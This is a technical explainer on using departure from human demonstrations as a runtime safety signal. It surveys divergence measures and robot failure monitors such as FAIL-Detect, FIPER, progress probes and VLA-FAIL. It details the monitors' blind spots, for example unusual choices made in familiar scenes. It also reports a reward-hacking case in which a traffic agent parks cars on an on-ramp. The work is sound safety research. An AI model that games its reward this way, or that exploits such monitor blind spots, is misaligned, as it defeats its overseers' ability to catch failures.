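# Divergence from Human Demonstrations as a Runtime Safety Signal

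## What counts as departing from human behavior, and why might it signal danger?

Artificial agents such as robot arms, self-driving cars and language models that operate software often do tasks that people also do and have left records of. Engineers can use these records to build a statistical model of how people do a task, and a program can compare an agent's behavior with that model while the agent is running. A large departure from human behavior may be a warning that the agent is about to do harm. Some designers go further and forbid such departures.

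Computer security has used a similar idea for decades. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace it to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who reasoned that breaking into a computer involves using it abnormally, so abnormal use could reveal a break-in. They objected that researchers had extended this assumption from single machines to whole networks with little checking. The assumption also needs checking for agents, which means defining "abnormal" and then finding out how closely it is related to danger.

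### Policies, demonstrations and reference policies

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. The rule is usually probabilistic, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in situation s. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) expresses the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting situation multiplied, for each step, by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for what follows. If two policies work in the same environment, dividing a trajectory's probability under one by its probability under the other cancels the environment's factors and leaves only the policies' action probabilities to compare.

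Demonstrations are recordings of people doing the task, such as driving logs or a surgeon's hand movements. Statisticians treat them as a sample from a demonstration distribution, the probability distribution over situations and actions that human behavior follows. Engineers cannot observe this distribution directly, so they train a human model on the demonstrations to estimate how likely a person is to take each possible action next, though the model may be wrong about real people.

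Departures are measured from a reference policy, which may be a human model or some other policy that people have reason to trust. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used fairly small neural networks whose results people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best available. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, have ordinary sampled humans in mind, and their argument requires trusting these humans only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

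Some experiments use a formula in place of human behavior. In the traffic simulations of Pan and colleagues, the human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard equation under which a car goes as fast as it can and slows when it gets too close to the car ahead. Departing from that equation counts as departing from human behavior only to the extent that the equation describes how people drive.

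### Measuring the distance

Surprisal is the simplest measure, since it requires only the human model and the agent's actions. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the human model gave to what the agent did:

surprisal = −ln h(a | s), where h is the human model.

Surprisal is measured in nats. An action with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. The surprisal of a sequence of actions is the sum of the surprisals of its steps. A penalty on high surprisal applies to any action the model rated unlikely, even if it is harmless.

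Surprisal scores a single action, while the other common measures compare two distributions, so they also require the agent's own probabilities or enough runs to estimate them. P is the agent's distribution over actions in a given situation, and Q is the reference policy's. The sums run over all actions a.

- **KL divergence, agent first:** KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]. It penalizes doing what the reference policy almost never does, and it is infinite if the agent sometimes does what the reference policy never does.
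- **KL divergence, reference first:** KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) ln [Q(a) / P(a)]. It penalizes leaving out what the reference policy does, and has no separate penalty for bizarre additions.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence:** ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q). It penalizes additions and omissions alike, with a ceiling of ln 2, about 0.69, however outlandish the act.
- **Hellinger distance:** the square root of ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))². It penalizes a shift of a given size more on a rare action than on a common one. (Pan and colleagues use the name for the quantity under the root.)
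- **Total variation:** ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|. It penalizes the amount of probability that has moved, regardless of where it went.
- **Chi-squared divergence:** Σ (P(a) − Q(a))² / Q(a). It penalizes additions to rare actions most severely of all, because the reference probability is the denominator.

All of these measures depend on the likelihood ratio P(a)/Q(a), the probability of an action under the agent's policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. They differ in how steeply the penalty climbs as the ratio grows. Suppose there are only two actions, and one agent raises the probability of an action from 0.4 to 0.5, while another raises it from one in a million to 0.1. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases, but KL(P‖Q) is 0.02 for the first change and 1.06 for the second, and the chi-squared divergence goes from 0.04 to about 10,000. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in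 *Correlated Proxies* that as the logarithm of the ratio grows, the KL penalty grows linearly and the chi-squared penalty exponentially. Someone who fears a single, very inhuman act therefore has reason to prefer chi-squared, although one badly estimated probability can make it far too large.

The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If a learner can produce only a single-peaked distribution of steering angles, minimizing KL(Q‖P) makes it cover both habits, so the peak lands in the middle and the learner drives into the obstacle. Minimizing KL(P‖Q) instead yields a learner that always goes left or always goes right. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that the same danger of averaging over human habits is a common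 argument for KL(P‖Q), the agent-first direction. The argument is at least as strong for a safety monitor, because an agent that never passes on the right has dropped a human habit without endangering anyone.

These formulas compare choices within a situation and can miss where the choices lead. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, over a whole run:

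μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ].

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over runs, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Substituting two occupancy measures for P and Q in any of the divergences above penalizes a policy for reaching situations that the reference policy seldom reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can matter with a simulated diabetes patient. Their agent tends to give slightly less insulin at each dose than the reference policy, but the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

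Occupancy also loses information, because it averages over the run and discards the order of events. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between two such averages never exceeds the divergence between the full trajectories. A small divergence in occupancy therefore does not rule out a large one between the trajectories.

### Ten deliveries

For example, a delivery robot can be compared with a model of human couriers. At every door, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to handing over the parcel, 0.25 to leaving it with a neighbor, 0.049 to taking it back to the depot and 0.001 to throwing it over the gate. In run A, the robot hands over nine parcels and throws one over the gate. In run B, it leaves all ten with neighbors. The table gives the surprisals, then the divergences calculated by treating the action frequencies in each run as the robot's policy.

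| Measure | Run A (nine handed over, one thrown) | Run B (ten left with neighbors) |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal, nats | 10.1 | 13.9 |
| Largest single surprisal, nats | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| KL(P‖Q), nats | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon, nats | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared | 10.2 | 3.0 |

By total surprisal, run B is the stranger one. By the largest single step it is run A, and by a wide margin. Most of the divergences agree with the total, while chi-squared agrees with the largest step. (KL(Q‖P) is infinite for both runs, since each leaves out something that couriers do.)

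If the model is right, run B is the rarer pattern, as its total indicates. A courier has a chance of about one in a million of leaving all ten parcels with neighbors, and about four in ten thousand of handing over nine and throwing one. Most customers would still rather have a robot that behaves like run B. Some of B's strangeness may also come from a crude model. Neighbors probably take in parcels in streaks, on streets where most people are out at work, and a model that took account of the previous doors would give run B a lower total.

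A real courier's ten deliveries would total 7.5 nats on average under this model, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Run A is little more than one standard deviation above that average, so an alarm on the total would probably miss the thrown parcel. A robot that hands over all ten parcels scores 3.6, well below the typical person, so low surprisal shows that behavior is predictable but not necessarily that it is typical.

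Security researchers met this difficulty early. Gates and Taylor report that Roy Maxion and Kymie Tan classified anomalies as new symbols, new sequences, or rare sequences. Gates and Taylor add a fourth kind, a change in how often something ordinary happens, which is the problem in run B. No single way of combining the steps suits every kind of anomaly. When Pan and colleagues tried to detect misbehaving policies, they combined the Hellinger distances of the steps by taking either their mean or their range. The mean did better on three of their five tasks and the range on two.

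### The argument and its premises

Departing from human behavior may signal danger because people who do a task every day avoid most of the catastrophic things they could do, through training, habit or fear. If an agent does something that people in its position almost never do, there is little human experience to suggest that the act is safe, so it deserves suspicion.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a further reason, which applies to agents that learn by maximizing a reward. Designers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy that tracks the real goal across the behavior they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short commutes, and the two went together under human-like driving. An agent that maximized average speed learned to stop its cars on the highway on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving quickly but meant that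 the cars on the ramp never arrived. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward while doing badly at what the designers wanted. It also takes the agent far from the reference policy, since "human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on on-ramps". On this account, a departure from human behavior signals danger because the link between speed and commute time held only for human-like driving, and outside it a high reward is no longer evidence that the agent is achieving the real goal.

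In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a related result for an agent that copies a human demonstrator. Their imitator keeps a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator so far. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-credible candidate gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability. These requests become rarer with time. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the theorem bounds how likely it can be with the imitator acting, even in a world that never resets. The only assumption about the demonstrator is that the true policy is among the candidates, which is harder to justify in a real setting such as a hospital than in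 a proof.

They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agency with fussy clients, who quit if the restaurant recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The theorem shows that an agent which stays close enough to a person keeps the person's unlikely disasters unlikely. An alarm depends on an inference in the other direction, from distance to danger, and for that one has to grant two premises:

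1. Danger is rare among the demonstrations.
2. Most acts that are rare among the demonstrations are dangerous.

The claim that dangerous behavior departs from human behavior and the claim that such departures are dangerous can each be true without the other. Gates and Taylor found a parallel pair of claims in anomaly detection. Denning had argued that attacks are anomalous. Her successors also assumed the reverse, that anomalous activity is malicious, and based much of the field on that assumption.

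Premise 1 depends on what the records contain. Denning's method builds profiles of normal use from past activity, and if that activity includes attacks, the profiles will treat them as normal. Similarly, a model of human behavior that learns from drivers who speed will give speeding a fairly high probability. The premise is believable for catastrophes, because they are rare and the people who collect demonstrations can often remove them. It is much weaker for everyday carelessness.

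Using human behavior as the reference relaxes a requirement of some attack detectors in computer security. These detectors group recent traffic into clusters and label the smallest clusters as attacks, which works only while attacks are a small share of the traffic. An agent that misbehaves all day would look normal compared with its own past, but it would still look unusual compared with a model of human behavior, as long as people rarely do the same dangerous things.

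Premise 2 is harder to believe as it stands, because an action can be unusual and still be a good idea. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on using predictive models safely, grants that pure imitation would have many of the safety benefits of drawing only on safe humans, but objects that nothing suggests such an imitator would be more capable than the people it copies. Anything an agent can do better than any person is by definition absent from the demonstrations, and a model of human behavior may well assign it as low a probability as a disaster. What counts as dangerous also varies from place to place. Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing traffic, which a military site may treat as malicious and a university as ordinary, even though its statistics could be identical at both.

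### Four cases

Crossing the two questions, whether an act is human-like and whether it is safe, gives four cases. Driving has everyday examples of each.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Like human behavior** | Slowing down near a school | Reading a text message at the wheel |
| **Unlike human behavior** | Coming to a full three-second stop at every empty crossing | Parking on a highway on-ramp |

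A measure of departure separates common behavior from unusual behavior, but the person using it wants to separate safe from dangerous. It correctly classifies the driver near the school and the car parked on the ramp. It misses the driver with the phone, because plenty of people do the same, and it raises a false alarm for the scrupulous car at the empty crossing. The signal's usefulness depends on how often these two errors occur, which no distance formula can determine. Gates and Taylor argued that both errors were common on computer networks, and that researchers who acknowledged this still gave it too little weight.

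### Score, alarm and limit

Engineers put the same measure to three different uses, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A score is used to compare systems. An evaluator runs several driving programs on the same roads, or on recordings of them, computes how closely each program matches recorded drivers, and ranks them. The scoring doesn't have to happen in real time, and nobody has to choose a threshold. Human-likeness may even be the goal in itself, for instance because other drivers find a human-like car easier to predict, and then neither premise about danger is needed.

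A runtime monitor scores a single run while the agent acts, using only the part of the trajectory that has already happened, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of dangerous runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. A monitor that flags 15 of 20 dangerous runs and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate. Engineers can set the threshold by hand or by conformal calibration, which uses past scores to bound the error rate if new runs resemble the old ones.

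To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). If every dangerous run is paired with every harmless one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the monitor gives the dangerous run the higher score, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ordering gives 100%. If throwing a parcel counts as dangerous and leaving ten with neighbors does not, total surprisal puts runs A and B in the wrong order, while the largest single surprisal puts them in the right order. A high AUROC does not guarantee that any threshold is good enough to use, because a monitor can order most pairs correctly and still raise too many false alarms.

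A limit acts on the agent's behavior directly. The designer either penalizes departure in the agent's training reward or caps the agent's divergence at a fixed budget. Cohen and colleagues' "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", named for this principle, measures departure by KL(P‖Q) over the agent's whole lifetime. For models that choose one action at a time, this equals the expected sum of the KL divergences of the single steps. Suppose an observer watches the actions to work out whether the agent or the reference policy is producing them. If it is the agent, the lifetime KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to gather under the course of events that would reveal the most. An agent with a small budget therefore has to remain hard to tell apart from the reference policy. Any outcome that is impossible under the reference policy is also impossible for an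 agent whose KL divergence is finite.

A limit on divergence depends only on the first premise, that dangerous acts are rare among the demonstrations. If many harmless or even excellent acts are also rare, the limit restricts them too, which lowers the agent's performance but not its safety. An alarm also depends on the second premise, that harmless acts are seldom rare, because each false alarm uses up the attention of whoever has to respond.

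## How does a monitor score a running robot, and which failures does it catch?

Robot arms that learn from people are convenient for testing such alarms, because researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times and see which runs fail. In imitation learning, a person guides the arm many times through a task such as folding a towel, and a policy learns to do what the person did. The policy is itself a rough model of human behavior, and it tends to fail in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

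In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, a monitor for such policies, at Toyota Research Institute. It learns only from successful runs because failures are too varied to collect. For example, in a simulated task of putting a square nut on a peg, the same policy sometimes let the nut slip, either early or late in the run, sometimes left it tilted on the peg, and sometimes never picked it up.

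The experiments count a run as a failure if the robot does not complete its task. A dropped nut is a failure even though it hurts nobody, while a robot that bumped someone's elbow but still folded the towel would count as a success. The experiments therefore test whether divergence from demonstrations predicts task failure, which is only a proxy for danger.

### From camera images to a single number

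The policy works in short plans. It predicts a sequence of future actions, carries out the first few, looks again and makes a new plan. At each new plan FAIL-Detect computes one score from the latest observations (features of the camera images, plus the state of the robot's own body), from the planned actions, or from both. A higher score means less resemblance to the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, and five of them recur in later work:

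- **lopO** is minus the log density of the observation. A neural network called a normalizing flow learns to transform observations from the demonstrations gradually into Gaussian noise. Keeping track of how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space along the way gives the density of any new observation.
- **logpZO** uses the same flow but considers only where the observation ends up. An observation like those in the demonstrations should land where Gaussian noise usually lands, so the score is the squared distance from the origin, ‖Z‖², where Z is the landing point.
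- **Random network distillation (RND)** uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the demonstrations. The score is the squared difference between their outputs, which tends to be large for inputs unlike those in training.
- **PCA-kmeans** compresses the demonstration observations, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new observation to the nearest cluster center.
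- **STAC** (statistical temporal action consistency), which Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples many plans at every step, 256 in these tests. Consecutive plans overlap in time, so STAC can measure how far the new batch disagrees with the previous one about the same future moments. It keeps a running total of the disagreement.

### Setting the threshold

Scores rise and fall even during a successful run, since gripping an object looks different from carrying it. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that changes over time. It learns the scores from human demonstrations, but sets the threshold by conformal calibration on the robot's own successful runs. Engineers collect these runs and split them into two groups. They average the first group's scores at each time step to get a curve of normal scores. For each run in the second group, they find the furthest its score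 rises above this curve, in some settings after adjusting for how much scores usually vary at that moment. They then pick a margin that 95% of these runs stay within, and add it to the curve to get the threshold.

The 95% follows from a counting argument. Suppose the second group has 19 calibration runs, and the robot then completes another successful run. Because all 20 runs happened under the same conditions, each is equally likely to contain the largest excursion. If the threshold is the largest excursion among the first 19, the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of crossing it.

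Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give a clear statement and proof of the guarantee for their own monitor, FIPER. With M calibration runs and a constant threshold equal to the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of their highest scores,

P(an alarm at any step of a new successful run) ≤ δ.

The bound covers the whole run, so a long run does not accumulate extra risk of a false alarm. It has conditions, however:

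- The new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and all of them must be independent. A new towel, a moved camera or an updated policy can break this condition.
- There must be enough calibration runs. Promising 5% takes at least 19, because with fewer the formula asks for a rank higher than M. In five of the eight hardware calibrations that Xu and colleagues list, the second group had fewer than 19 runs. The smallest had 12, which can support a bound of about 8% at best.
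- The runs that set the threshold must not also have trained the score. Römer and colleagues reused the same runs for both and acknowledge that the proof does not strictly cover this, though they found that it worked well.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound applies only to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 19 runs and a target of 5%, there is about a 14% chance that the threshold they get has an actual false-alarm rate above 10%.

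The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor detects, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Römer and colleagues explain that a similar guarantee for the detection rate would require examples of failures, which they set out to do without. And because the bound applies to successful runs, an operator can't use it alone to work out what share of the alarms will be false, which depends on how often the robot fails.

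### How well FAIL-Detect worked

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks, both in ordinary conditions and with the camera shifted 10 cm upward partway through to imitate a bump. They also tested them on a real two-armed robot, which either folded a red towel or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. In simulation, they ran one kind of policy 1,000 times per task in ordinary conditions and 2,000 times with the shifted camera. They ran a slower kind 125 and 250 times, respectively. Each hardware setting had 20 or 50 runs.

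They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that the monitor does not flag. Guessing gives 50%. The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. An engineer should expect somewhat lower accuracy, because the best score in each setting was identified after the results were in, and a deployed robot needs a score chosen in advance.

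The logpZO score was probably the safest choice, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 on hardware. RND was close behind, with 10 and 8. PCA-kmeans ranked in the top three in only 3 of the simulated comparisons, but in 7 of those on hardware.

STAC was in the top three in 9 of the 16 simulated comparisons, but Xu and colleagues left it out of the hardware tests because sampling 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. They tested only half of the original system, which pairs STAC with a vision-language model that monitors task progress.

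STAC's alarms came late, too. On the square-nut task the average alarm came at step 352, while a successful run took about 151 steps, so elapsed time alone would already have shown that something was wrong. Römer and colleagues found the likely reason when they compared running totals with sliding windows. A running total grows with the length of a run, and failed runs last longer, so the total largely measures length. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying threshold, the average alarm on the same task came at step 119. Römer and colleagues also found that judging by a single step flagged most successful runs, because one odd camera frame was enough to trigger an alarm.

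### When the conditions change

The weakest results came from the real robot after the researchers changed its starting conditions. In one test, the towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar blue spatula. In another, the robot had to wipe up the spill with a green towel, although its training data had only white and gray towels. When the researchers set the threshold using successful runs under the old conditions, most of the scores flagged most runs, and in some settings they flagged almost every successful run.

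The robot folded the crumpled towel in 58% of 50 runs and cleaned up with the green towel in 52% or 76% of runs, depending on the policy. Flagging nearly every run therefore caused false alarms on more than half of all runs.

The new objects changed the camera features, which raised the scores from the first moment, before the robot had done anything wrong. The robot also moved more slowly and jerkily even when it succeeded, which raised the scores further. The old threshold was based on successful runs with a flat towel of the right color, so it could not show how far successful runs stray in other conditions. The conformal guarantee did not cover these runs, so they did not violate it.

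Xu and colleagues suggest that such clumsy successes should perhaps count as failures. That might suit a factory that needs smooth work, but an operator who gets an alarm on almost every run still cannot tell which runs to stop. They also propose recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions, and used 17 to 20 runs per setting. This requires someone to notice that the conditions have changed and to supervise the robot by other means until it has succeeded often enough.

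Bumping the camera in simulation caused much less trouble, and thresholds from the ordinary runs still worked well. How badly an old threshold fails seems to depend on how sensitive the policy is to the change, which is hard to know beforehand.

### Strange situations and strange choices

None of the nine scores in FAIL-Detect measures the surprisal of the robot's actions. One obstacle is that these robots' policies plan by gradually refining random noise, which can produce a plan without giving its probability.

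Five of the nine scores, including lopO, logpZO and PCA-kmeans, take only observations as input. They detect unfamiliar situations, but cannot detect an unusual choice until it changes the camera images. If a delivery robot stood at an ordinary door with an ordinary parcel and its next planned movement was to throw the parcel over the gate, all five scores would be normal, and they might stay normal until the parcel was in the air. In terms of occupancy measures, these scores measure only whether people visit a situation, not what they do there.

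STAC takes only actions as input, but it compares them with the policy's own earlier plans instead of with human behavior, so a policy that steadily carries out a terrible plan would look consistent. RND, as Xu and colleagues used it on the robot, takes both observations and actions, so it could in principle react to a strange action in a familiar scene. It would also react to an ordinary action in a strange scene, and the score doesn't show which occurred.

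Some dangerous choices quickly lead to strange situations, and an observation score may be good enough for those. Xu and colleagues show scores jumping at the moment a nut slips from the gripper, or when two arms drop a hammer they are passing between them. These alarms are useful if the robot can try again, but they come too late if the drop itself is the harm.

### How unfamiliar data can look likely

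Scores like lopO depend on the assumption that a model of the training data will give low density to anything unlike that data. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

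Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be far from a typical sample. The observations in the square-nut task consist of 274 numbers. When 274 numbers are drawn from a standard Gaussian, the sum of their squares is nearly always between 200 and 350. The point where all 274 are zero has the highest density, about 10⁵⁹ times that of a typical sample, yet samples almost never land close to it. An unfamiliar but bland input can resemble that point, and a detector that looks only for low density will miss it. In the courier model, the run of ten handovers was such a point.

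Density also depends on the coordinates. For a normalizing flow,

ln p(O) = ln p(Z) + a term for how much the flow stretches space around O,

and the second term can raise the density of an observation without the observation being any more familiar. It is also hard to compute accurately when an observation contains hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues expected logpZO to do better than lopO because it drops this term.

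Dropping it does not solve the first problem. The logpZO score is ‖Z‖², and FAIL-Detect raises an alarm only when the score is too high, so a strange observation that the flow happens to send near the origin would look very normal. Also flagging scores that are too low could catch this case.

Several later methods avoid density altogether and look for signs that the model lacks knowledge. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, who cite the 2019 finding, use a small group of policies trained on the same data. Where the data settle what to do, the policies should agree, and elsewhere they may drift apart. Each policy turns noise into an action by pushing it in some direction at every stage s between 0 and 1. If u₁ and u₂ are the directions that two policies choose, the KL divergence between their action distributions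 is

KL(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s / (1 − s)] E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds,

where E averages over the half-finished actions of the first policy. The monitor estimates this for every pair and averages the results. They report that it detects failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Both sides of this divergence are versions of the robot's own policy, so it measures how well the demonstrations determine the action, which is a different thing from how far the action departs from them.

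Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found a related problem in world models, which are networks that predict what will happen if the robot takes a given action. Their example is a simulated car whose training data never included driving into a forbidden zone. When the world model predicted the result of driving in, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot outside. The predicted scene looked entirely familiar, so a score based on it would not have flagged the danger. Seo and colleagues therefore score the step from one scene to the next by how much several separately trained predictors disagree about it.

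### Requiring two signs of trouble

A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so FIPER tries to reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of trouble. It applies RND to the policy's internal summary of the observations, and it also samples a batch of plans and measures their entropy, or how thinly they are spread over different positions of the arm. Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because when a robot may go left or right around an obstacle, its plans have a high variance but fall into two tight groups, which keeps the entropy low. Entropy rises when the policy has no clear plan and the samples scatter. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals pass their thresholds.

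Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, and averaged the results over δ targets between 1% and 10%. The table compares requiring both signs with requiring only one, under three kinds of threshold. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when the monitor caught a failure.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection time |
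|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Conformal, time-varying | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signs | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Both signs | Set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either sign | Conformal, time-varying | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either sign | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either sign | Set separately at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The headline result is a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. It comes from the third row, where the monitor catches 91% of failures but flags about a third of the successes. The conformal guarantee does not cover that threshold, because it treats each step separately. The first row has the same balanced accuracy, and the guarantee covers its threshold. However, it misses more than a quarter of the failures and catches the rest later.

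Even in the first row, the false-alarm rate of 16% is above every target. The guarantee does not cover the changed block sizes, chair positions and ropes included in the test runs. The two real tasks also had only 10 calibration runs each, enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10% but no stricter limit. All the methods benefited somewhat because the researchers chose each one's window length and threshold type by its results on these same five tasks.

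### Monitors for general-purpose robots

The robots so far had each learned one task. A vision-language-action model is a larger policy that can do many tasks, using camera images and a written instruction as input. Such a model constantly encounters new scenes and handles many of them, so Römer, Seeliger and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar observation alone does not reliably indicate failure.

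In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared several monitors on 600 runs of one such model, π0.5, across six simulated tasks. Half of the runs failed. They then trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the tasks. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs.

| Monitor | What it uses | All tasks known | Tasks new to the monitor |
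|---|---|---|---|
| lopO | Camera images | 88% | 67% |
| logpZO | The model's internal activity | 90% | 63% |
| RND, as in FIPER | Camera images | 87% | 66% |
| Plan entropy, as in FIPER | Planned actions | 79% | 84% |
| STAC | Planned actions | 48% | 48% |
| SAFE-MLP (trained on failures too) | The model's internal activity | 93% | 90% |
| Progress probe | The model's internal activity | 91% | 90% |

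The three familiarity scores lose more than 20 points on new tasks. The policy had been trained on all six tasks, so they were new only to the monitor. An operator who taught a robot a new task and forgot to update this kind of monitor would probably get many false alarms while the robot worked normally. The table is not a clean comparison of lopO and logpZO, because they had different inputs here.

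The progress probe also learns from successful demonstrations alone, but it compares a more general quantity, the amount of the task remaining. It estimates this from the model's internal activity and compares it with the amount left at that time in an average demonstration. If the robot is too far behind, it raises an alarm. On a real arm, with tasks new to the monitor, it reached an AUROC of 81% for individual moments, against 69% for logpZO and at most 61% for the others.

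The monitor usually catches failures late. In simulation, at a 5% false-alarm rate, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by the halfway point and 64% by the end. It also doesn't flag robots that are ahead of schedule, so it would miss one that saved time by skipping a careful step. On the real arm, the probe oddly scored 26% on pouring coffee beans when its training data included that task, far worse than guessing, and 84% when it didn't. Each task had only 20 test runs, so single-task figures deserve little weight.

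STAC's result was slightly worse than guessing, but its performance depends on which model controls the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested STAC on two models in a large simulated benchmark and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects both what share of failures a monitor catches and what share of its alarms are right. STAC scored almost a perfect 1.00 with X-VLA but only 0.45 with π0.5, so a good result with one model is weak evidence of a good result with another.

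Their own monitor combines two scores and raises an alarm if either is high. One is the distance between the model's internal features and those in its training data, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The other compares each plan with the previous one, like STAC, but uses only one plan per step. The whole monitor adds 1.3% to 2.2% to the computing time. The plan comparison worked well when a failing robot moved in jerks, and the feature distance worked well when it kept retrying the same movement. But because either score can raise an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 10% if each score has a rate of up to 5%. FIPER's stricter rule keeps the bound at 5%.

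Seligmann and colleagues point out that their monitor can miss a robot that smoothly stops halfway or smoothly does something other than the instructed task, because in both cases the features look familiar and the plans agree with each other. They add that nobody should rely on such a monitor alone for safety around people.

Another approach is to collect examples of failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, labeled 3,180 runs with the help of a language model, which cost about one cent per failed run. They trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, on the moments before each failure so that it would learn what leads up to one. Having examples of failures also let them calibrate for both false alarms and early detections. The method looks for thresholds that, with 90% confidence, keep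 false alarms below one target and early detections above another. If it finds none, it returns no threshold.

The method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the target. When it returned one, it met both targets every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those cases. Ordinary conformal methods, which always return a threshold, met their false-alarm targets on new tasks in at most 21% of the experiments. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 experiments, but the gap between the methods is large.

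Early warning on new tasks remains hard even with this extra information. Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection only if it comes no later than the failure, and they average the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20%, and a perfect monitor would score 100%. On a real robot doing a task it had not trained on, VLA-TuG scored 25.8%, the highest score of any monitor they tested there.

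### What happens after the alarm

FAIL-Detect, FIPER, the progress probe and VLA-FAIL only raise an alarm, leaving the response to a person or another program. Seligmann and colleagues list human takeover as future work. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure. In demonstrations, the robot paused, a corrective program nudged the arm toward the right object or place, and the policy resumed. In one demonstration, this got a bowl into the correct side of a drying rack. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work.

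UNISafe, a system by Seo and colleagues, both monitors the robot and intervenes. It learns a backup policy and a value for each situation, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best from then on. Before each action, the system predicts the next situation, and if that situation's value is too low, the backup policy takes over. When calculating these values, UNISafe counts situations where its predictors disagree too much as failures, so the backup policy steers away from them as well. Conformal calibration sets the limit on disagreement and aims to keep most familiar steps within it. UNISafe treats steps beyond the limit as dangerous as a precaution, although the calibration doesn't show that they are, so it may interrupt a robot that was doing fine.

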